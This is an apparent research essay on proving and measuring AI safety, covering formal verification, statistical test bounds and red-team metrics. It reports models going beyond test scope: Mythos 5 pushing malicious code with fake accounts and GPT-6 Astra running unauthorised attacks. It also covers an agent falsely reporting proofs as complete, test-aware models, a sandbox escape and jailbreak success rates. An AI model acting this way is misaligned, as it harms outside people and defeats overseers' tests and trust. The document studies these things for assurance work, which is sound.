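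Tegmark and Omohundro compare requiring proof of safety before deployment to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a government agency before it can sell a medicine. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal. The talk describes a small success with addition, an easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. An automated tool extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as a program and helped prove the program correct for all numbers.

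### The gap between the proof and the world

A proof applies to a description of a system, and the real system may differ from it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even what the software would do if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

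Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that the requirements for a critical computer come from an analysis of the whole plant it belongs to, including how the two interact. If that analysis is wrong, software that provably meets its requirements can still cause an accident.

Dickson adds that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a proof applies to the system they are using. For example, someone who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether that chatbot is the one answering. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would help, since they would check the proof before running the program, but somebody would still have to inspect the chips.

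Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, for example, the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use something measurable in place of harm, but a capable system might then find harmful actions that score well on the measure.

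A commenter in the online discussion of Dickson's essay shows that the problem arises even when only software is involved. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended and resists attack, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The specification would have to cover every way every other system could go wrong.

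One reply is to seek a narrower proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens but no theory of harm. A reader of Dickson's essay calls its argument a straw man for assuming that a proof would require simulating the entire human body. This criticism is only partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. A list would not be enough for that, because it would omit pathogens that nobody has made yet. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

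The world model is the weakest part of the proposal, and Dalrymple and colleagues provide a formula that shows how much depends on it. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a confidence of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

that the system will meet its specification in reality. Suppose that each of the example agent's tasks is one step and that the world model is wrong once in a billion tasks. Over the 3.65 billion tasks in a year, the formula gives about 0.026, so the proof supports less than 3% confidence that the year will pass without a violation. For 99% confidence, the model could be wrong at most once in about 360 billion tasks. That is the same limit the agent had to meet without a proof, so the problem has merely moved from the agent to the world model. The calculation is pessimistic, since many errors in the model would do no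 harm, but somebody would have to show that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it accurate. Martínez Suñé makes a related point against Dickson, that the approach never depended on a failure rate of zero. Another answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so if AI can become that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This answer is less convincing, because the AI's predictions may come from a model that no human can audit. Also, a dangerous plan has to work only once, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier approves.

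Proponents of mathematical proof can best defend it by arguing that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but a proof is still no more certain than its least certain assumption, which undercuts the claim that proof provides a different order of confidence from other evidence.

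People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but if the set is wide enough to be trustworthy, the requirement may rule out nearly everything useful. If a nurse might respond to a message in any way, the agent cannot prove that any message to a nurse is safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, says the approach is meant for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter there asks how anyone would construct a reliable description of human psychology, or specify that the AI must not exploit it.

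In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have formal models of their fields based on those laws. Another participant objects that these models depend heavily on measurement, and that nobody could work out in detail how water freezes from fundamental physics alone. Omohundro adds that, in practice, engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify.

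### Proving the software around the model

Omohundro's own priority in that discussion is to protect computers and other infrastructure from attack by AI. The objections are much weaker here because a program's environment is mostly other software, which engineers can describe exactly, and many of the properties are easy to specify. For example, nobody should be able to log in without valid credentials.

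The example agent needs access to a hospital's systems, but it may not need permission to shut them down. A developer could route all the agent's commands through a small program that blocks shutdowns, and prove that no shutdown command can get through. That proof would hold for any number of tasks and any model behind the agent, however badly the model behaved. A verified sandbox would also have helped OpenAI with the model that got out of its sandbox. Neither proof would stop an agent from persuading a technician to switch the computers off.

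Donaldson and colleagues are working on another component in Keystone, a project funded by a British government research agency. They aim to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's weights and the preceding text mathematically determine what the software should compute for the next word. Proving that it computes this correctly, and that one customer's data cannot leak to another, would be valuable. But if the model's answer is harmful, verified software will still deliver it.

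Checking an agent's actions one at a time has limits too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents as they run is the only one of these approaches with demonstrated use in real products, and that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in agents completing their tasks safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it cannot replace work on the safety of the AI itself. That seems right, because verified components limit what a badly behaved system can reach, but the developer still needs other evidence about what it will do with the access it has.

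### When AI writes the proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the making of proof-carrying software into four steps: finding a method, specifying what the software must do, writing it, and proving that it meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones. AI has since become good at both, and it now writes computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems. Donaldson saw a clear jump in ability with the models of late 2025. AI suits this work because a checker can reject wrong proofs, so they waste time but do not create false confidence.

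In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and a proof tool confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had generated. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand, though the estimate rests on a single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that it was free of run-time errors.

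Some of the proved software was still wrong. In one program, an agent put two fields in the wrong order in the code that makes encryption keys. The program passed every proof and even appeared to connect to another computer, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it. An agent also told the checking tool to assume that certain conditions were true when it could not prove them, and then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed.

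*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results depend on the specification by giving 500 real programming problems to Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the solutions that passed every test were flawed. Supplying a correct formal specification raised the share of problems solved from 85% to 95%. Specifications the model wrote itself brought no improvement, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of the rest covered only part of the required behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise reports that AI translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning.

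Mathematicians agreed on the exact statements of famous theorems long before anyone proved them, so those theorems are a misleading guide to proving safety. For a safety claim, somebody has to write the statement, and software that checks the proof cannot establish whether the statement expresses what people want. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs, but that this alone does not reduce the work of establishing whether to trust them. Some technical limits also remain. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change what automatic verifiers can handle, since a clever language model does not reduce the number of states that a system can be in.

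AI can propose and criticise specifications and world models, and find cases where two versions disagree. Ma and colleagues used AI reviewers to look for correct programs that each specification would reject and faulty ones that it would accept. They also required each specification to reject the original faulty code. Such checks can raise confidence in a specification considerably, but they are a form of testing and don't provide mathematical certainty.

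It would be unreasonable to demand proof that a general-purpose AI system is harmless, because nobody can state precisely what would have to be proved. Demanding proofs for the software that confines the system, controls its permissions and shuts it down is much more reasonable than it was a few years ago, when each proof might have taken years of expert work. A regulator can use a proof checker to verify the derivation and focus on reviewing the specification, starting by trying to design a harmful system that would satisfy it.

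## Statistical bounds from testing

Statistical testing requires little more than the ability to recognise a harmful result, which people often can do even though nobody can define harm formally for a general-purpose system. Testers run the system on tasks like those it will be used for, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence. They don't have to understand how the system works inside.

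### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each task with probability *p*, and that failures are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the system passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

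*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a system that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If the testers see one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they see two, to about 6.3/*n*.

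For the example agent, 3 million clean tests would support the claim that it causes severe harm in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, that still allows 10 severe harms a day. The limit that follows from the agent's yearly allowance, 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per task, would require

3 / (2.7 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.1 trillion

clean tests, or about 300 years of the agent's traffic. A developer could run many copies at once, but even at one cent a task the tests would cost $11 billion, and somebody or something would have to check every result.

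The required testing is equivalent to 300 years of use, however many tasks the agent does a year. If it does *N* tasks a year and its probability of causing severe harm must not exceed 1% a year, the limit per task is 0.01/*N*, and the rule of three requires 300*N* tests without severe harm. Small deployments are therefore much easier to test. An agent that did 1,000 tasks a year would need only 300,000 such tests, which is quite feasible.

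The 95% is also easy to misread. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that it describes how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass, not the probability that the claim is true, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. Suppose a regulator tests 100 systems, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail slightly more often than once in a million tasks. After 3 million tests each, the 10 perfect systems pass, but so do four or five of the others. Only about 69% of the systems that pass meet the limit, although each has passed at 95% confidence.

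### What a clean record predicts

To get the probability that a claim is true, an assessor needs a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before any testing, and then updates it with the test results. This is the Bayesian approach to statistics. Littlewood and Strigini applied it to an assessor who knows almost nothing at the start and treats all failure rates as equally likely. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

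*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

A system with failure rate *λ* has a chance of e^(−*λt*) of running for a time *t* without failing. A clean record of length *t*₀ therefore gives each possible *λ* a weight proportional to e^(−*λt*₀), so high rates get little weight. Averaging the chance of running for a further time *t* without failure over these weights gives the fraction above.

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another year. For the example agent, 3 million clean tasks would give a 3 in 13 chance, or 23%, of getting through the next day without a severe harm. A 99% chance of a clean year would require 99 clean years first. This is less than the 300 years under the rule of three, because the formula averages over the possible failure rates, while the rule gives a limit on the rate with 95% confidence.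 Even so, 99 years of testing is impractical.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such an ignorant assessor is unrealistic, so they ask how confident an assessor must already be for a feasible test to be enough. In their example, the system must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers have seen it run for a thousand. One prior that meets this requirement after the test gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before it. The test raises that to 50%, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the prior.

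A developer's track record doesn't justify enough confidence either. If *n* earlier products all met a standard and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh has about a 92% chance of being safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

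Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

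They also identified an exception, a system that rarely has to act but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a month in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days. Few AI agents are like this, but a mechanism for shutting one down might be.

### Starting from what an assessor can defend

Since the prior matters so much, an assessor who picks a convenient one can reach almost any conclusion. Few people could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that forcing them to do so adds unjustified assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only what the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one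 that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose that the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and wants to show that it is at most *p*, a looser limit. For a clean test record, the worst prior puts probability *θ* on a failure rate of exactly *ε*. It puts the rest on a rate just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

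*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues worked through this for driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A manufacturer aims to make its car a hundred times safer than a human driver and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe.

| What the assessor believes before road tests | Miles needed without a death |
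|---|---|
| Nothing (rule of three) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the car is 100 times safer | 476 million |

The required testing falls to a quarter when there are good grounds for optimism, but exceeds what the rule of three requires when the grounds are weak. To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

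A single death would undo most of the advantage. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while an assessor who starts with all failure rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion. This is because the worst prior after a death is one in which a good car is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

If the assessor starts with the same 90% confidence that the example agent is a hundred times safer than its limit, the agent would need about 75 years of clean traffic instead of 300. At 95% starting confidence, it would need none. The method still has the problem that Littlewood and Strigini found, but it shows how much of the assurance comes from the prior. That prior may be defensible for some harms, for instance when a verified program blocks the commands that would cause them.

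In conservative inference, the worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another can be too optimistic. As the assessor can defend more detailed beliefs, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

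### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Counting only passes and failures loses information when the system is a language model. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Testers who submit that request only once will nearly always record a pass.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small, safety-trained open models, without using any tricks to get round the training. When they took only the most likely response from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

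If testers know the probability of a harmful answer to each question, they can forecast failures their tests never produced. To do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the ten test questions most likely to produce a harmful answer and converted each question's probability *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect the highest score among *n* questions to rise linearly with log *n*. The researchers fitted this line and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

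Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could see this trend before any test had produced a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of trials, the method gave false reassurance by underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

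The forecasts work better as warnings than as bounds. They have no stated confidence level, and the researchers checked them only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. To forecast a year of the example agent's work from a million test tasks, a developer would have to extrapolate by a factor of 3,650. The forecasts also depend on only ten questions, so the choice of test set can change them considerably.

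Measuring the probabilities is expensive too. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to cover all harmful answers, using importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it runs, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much likelier it was than the original to give each answer. With *k* answers, the estimate is

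(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not, *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model, and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers would have about a 5% chance of containing one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely than under the original, 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 250 of them. Each is weighted by 1/5,000 to correct for this, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

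The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before they answer. With a limited number of samples, it may miss kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version seldom gives. Even a twentyfold reduction would only bring the example agent's 300 years down to 15, but the technique makes it much easier to find moderately rare failures while there is still time to fix them.

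### Whether the tests match real use

All of these calculations assume the tests are a fair sample of the system's operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for a different one.

Language models are unusually sensitive to how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each of their harmful questions 25 times, as ordinary users might, without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A test set containing only the original wording would greatly underestimate the risk.

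Situations missing from the test set are an even bigger problem. If one in a million of the example agent's tasks is of a kind the testers never included, it will meet ten such tasks a day, and the test statistics don't show how it will handle them. For test results alone to show that the agent meets its limit, the kinds of task left out of the test set could make up no more than about three in a trillion of its tasks. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, gives a much more representative sample than questions that testers invent, but people may use a new model differently, and inputs chosen by hostile users are not a random sample.

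### Failures that come in clusters

The assumption that test results are independent often fails as well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Successive inputs tend to resemble each other, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather, so a system that meets one input it can't handle is likely to meet more. A failure can also corrupt the system's memory and cause further failures.

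Clustering reduces the evidence a test set provides. Suppose the example agent's 3 million tests consist of 10,000 scenarios with 300 variations each, and the agent always passes or fails all the variations of a scenario together. The testers then have only 10,000 independent results, so the limit rises from 1 in a million to 3 in 10,000, which would allow 3,000 severe harms a day. Test sets that AI systems generate in bulk are likely to have this problem, since many of the items will be close copies of each other.

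Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor is unsure whether test outcomes are independent, and doesn't have enough confidence in the system to begin with, a growing run of tests without failures will eventually reduce that confidence. A very long run without failures may suggest that the outcomes are linked, in which case each new success adds little evidence. In some of their scenarios, a few scattered failures would give more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the tests are independent.

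### Judging the results

Testers also have to notice the failures. With millions of results they need software to do most of the judging, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes. If the judge misses a share *m* of failures at random, the limit under the rule of three becomes

3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)]

so a judge that misses nine failures in ten makes the limit ten times weaker. Misses are seldom random, though. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of failure, more tests won't reveal it. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

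Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily testers can undercount incidents. The company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It checked about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. But its AI-assisted search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access had missed some, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. An assessor who had used the July count would have underestimated the known total by a quarter.

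The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car and can fail either by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They found that if the log records only that a failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Similarly, if a log shows only that the example agent made four errors in 50,000 tasks, the agent could have needlessly refused four tasks or disabled four hospitals.

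Salako and Muhammad also point out that an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. The same problem arises when a monitor blocks an AI agent's suspicious actions. Counting every blocked action as a prevented disaster would exaggerate the danger, while counting none would hide it.

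### Changes to the system

Test results apply to the version that was tested, but AI developers change their systems constantly, and a newer version isn't always safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared OpenAI's then new GPT-6 Astra with two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than either predecessor, so an assessor who relied on the older models' results would have underestimated how often it did this.

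Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a test record still counts as evidence after the system or its operating environment changes. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles in the example above, and the manufacturer then releases a new version or moves the car to another city.

| Confidence that the car is no less safe after the change | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
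| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version had met its safety target. An AI developer who retrains a model could rarely justify even 80% confidence that it is no worse for every kind of harm.

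Fixing a fault changes the program too, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could make it worse by any amount. Running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. Even if every fix works, later fixes help less, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for a program whose failure rate had fallen as its developers removed six faults. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability expected in aviation, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

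### Models that recognise tests

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 could with some traditional test sets. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it mistakes for real use count as evidence. If the example agent recognises 99% of its 3 million clean tests, only 30,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

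A 2026 case shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behaviour in a test. In July, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code. It described the people it was attacking as simulated. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

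If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, the incident would be weak evidence about its conduct in ordinary use. AISI therefore replayed the episode in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary the model had written of its work just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another AI simulated the results of its actions, so nobody could be hurt.

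With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. Yet with only about four, it said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

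Because of this gap between answers and actions, a test that works by asking questions can bound the rate of bad answers but not the rate of bad actions. Jones and colleagues, for example, also forecast how often a model would seek power, using its choices in multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that these choices might not reflect its behaviour in open-ended work.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the comparison, was the only one that never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its suspicion that its alignment was being tested, since models that suspect this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Both may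 have contributed, and we can't separate their effects from the clean results alone. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of this part of the study.

Tests can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use, if it misbehaves because it recognises the test and thinks nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are in real use. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its target was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any human user of AI coding tools might have. A monitor that reads such reasoning may also accept it as an excuse.

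A failed test counts against a model whether or not the model detected that it was being tested, but a pass counts in its favour only as far as testers can show that the model did not distinguish the test from real use. This becomes harder to show as models improve.

### Evidence from deployment itself

Real use is the only setting that testers don't have to disguise, and it has the right operational profile by definition. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method that uses this by deploying a system in stages. The developer keeps the first stage small to limit the risk, then expands deployment as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

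Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that after *t*₀ clean tasks, an assessor who started out ignorant can expect the next *t*₀/99 to be clean with 99% probability. After 3 million clean tests, the example agent could begin deployment with about 30,000 real tasks, or 0.3% of a day's traffic, and each later stage could be about 1% larger than the last. Doubling the record of clean tasks would take about 70 stages, and the chance of getting through all of them without a severe harm is one half. An assessor with a strong, well-supported prior could expand deployment much faster.

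Staging a deployment limits how many tasks the system does before its developer finds out about a problem and can stop, but it doesn't make any single task safer. Staging is valuable if the worst failure would disable one hospital's computers for a day. It gives little protection against an irreversible failure, because stopping after the first one would be too late.

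## Failure rates found by red teams

A red team tries to find the few inputs that make a system fail before hostile users do. Its success rate depends on the team as well as the system, because a more skilled team, a longer search or better access would produce a higher rate for the same model.

### How much depends on the tester

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted easier but forbidden targets in the software around the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In simulations by the UK AISI, however, Astra made more unauthorised attacks than Sol. Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of those simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

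Both testers had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so the difference in their results most likely comes from the choice of scenarios, though Astra may also have recognised one kind of test more easily than the other. OpenAI cautions that its rate of zero is based on two planted targets in one unusual kind of task.

Tests of resistance to misuse vary just as much. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets round a model's safeguards. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those seeking high-risk biological help, while Astra refused 97.3%. The 5.8% figure understates GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance in real use, because the prompts were aimed at models like it and OpenAI tested it without the separate classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product. In July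 the research organisation FAR.AI had attacked the safeguards of four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two that withstood every attack.

Failure rates also depend on how much access attackers have. If anyone can download a model, attackers can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitor. According to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, such models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. OpenAI let its own red team read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, which customers cannot see. Results from this kind of testing overstate what an outsider could do in the same time, but overestimating this risk is safer than underestimating it.

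### Success rates, hours and severity

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were allowed. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt.

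Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% when the attempt sought help with chemical weapons. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be lower, because some requests may fail every time, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

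Another measure is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that allowed biological misuse of the earlier system, but achieving the same on the later one took over 7 hours and a newly invented attack. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

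The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours reflects real work by developers, but each figure comes from a single search. If a search is equally likely to succeed in every hour, one success after 7 hours is consistent, at 90% confidence, with an average search time of about 2 to 140 hours.

The hours also apply only to the kind of harm tested. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A more capable model does not necessarily resist attack better. In data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and it attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into defences.

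FAR.AI measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards in dollars. It could reliably break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and Grok's weakest area for $24. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Dollars are easier than hours to compare with an attacker's budget, and $14,000 would not deter a well-funded criminal group.

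Success rates and costs don't measure how useful the answers were. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the information could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has therefore proposed a severity rating that grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the rating to the standard scores for software flaws.

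OpenAI's testers check how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks, and then how far the attack degrades the model's abilities. A jailbreak is less serious if it impairs the model so much that it can't write working code.

### Recent exercises

Developers test safeguards with their own staff, hired red teams, access programmes for researchers, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who get past the safeguards (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). OpenAI ran a bounty on GPT-5.5, with testing from 28 April to 27 July, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). It offered $25,000 to the first person to write a single prompt that got all five biological safety questions past the safeguards in a fresh chat, and smaller awards for partial success.

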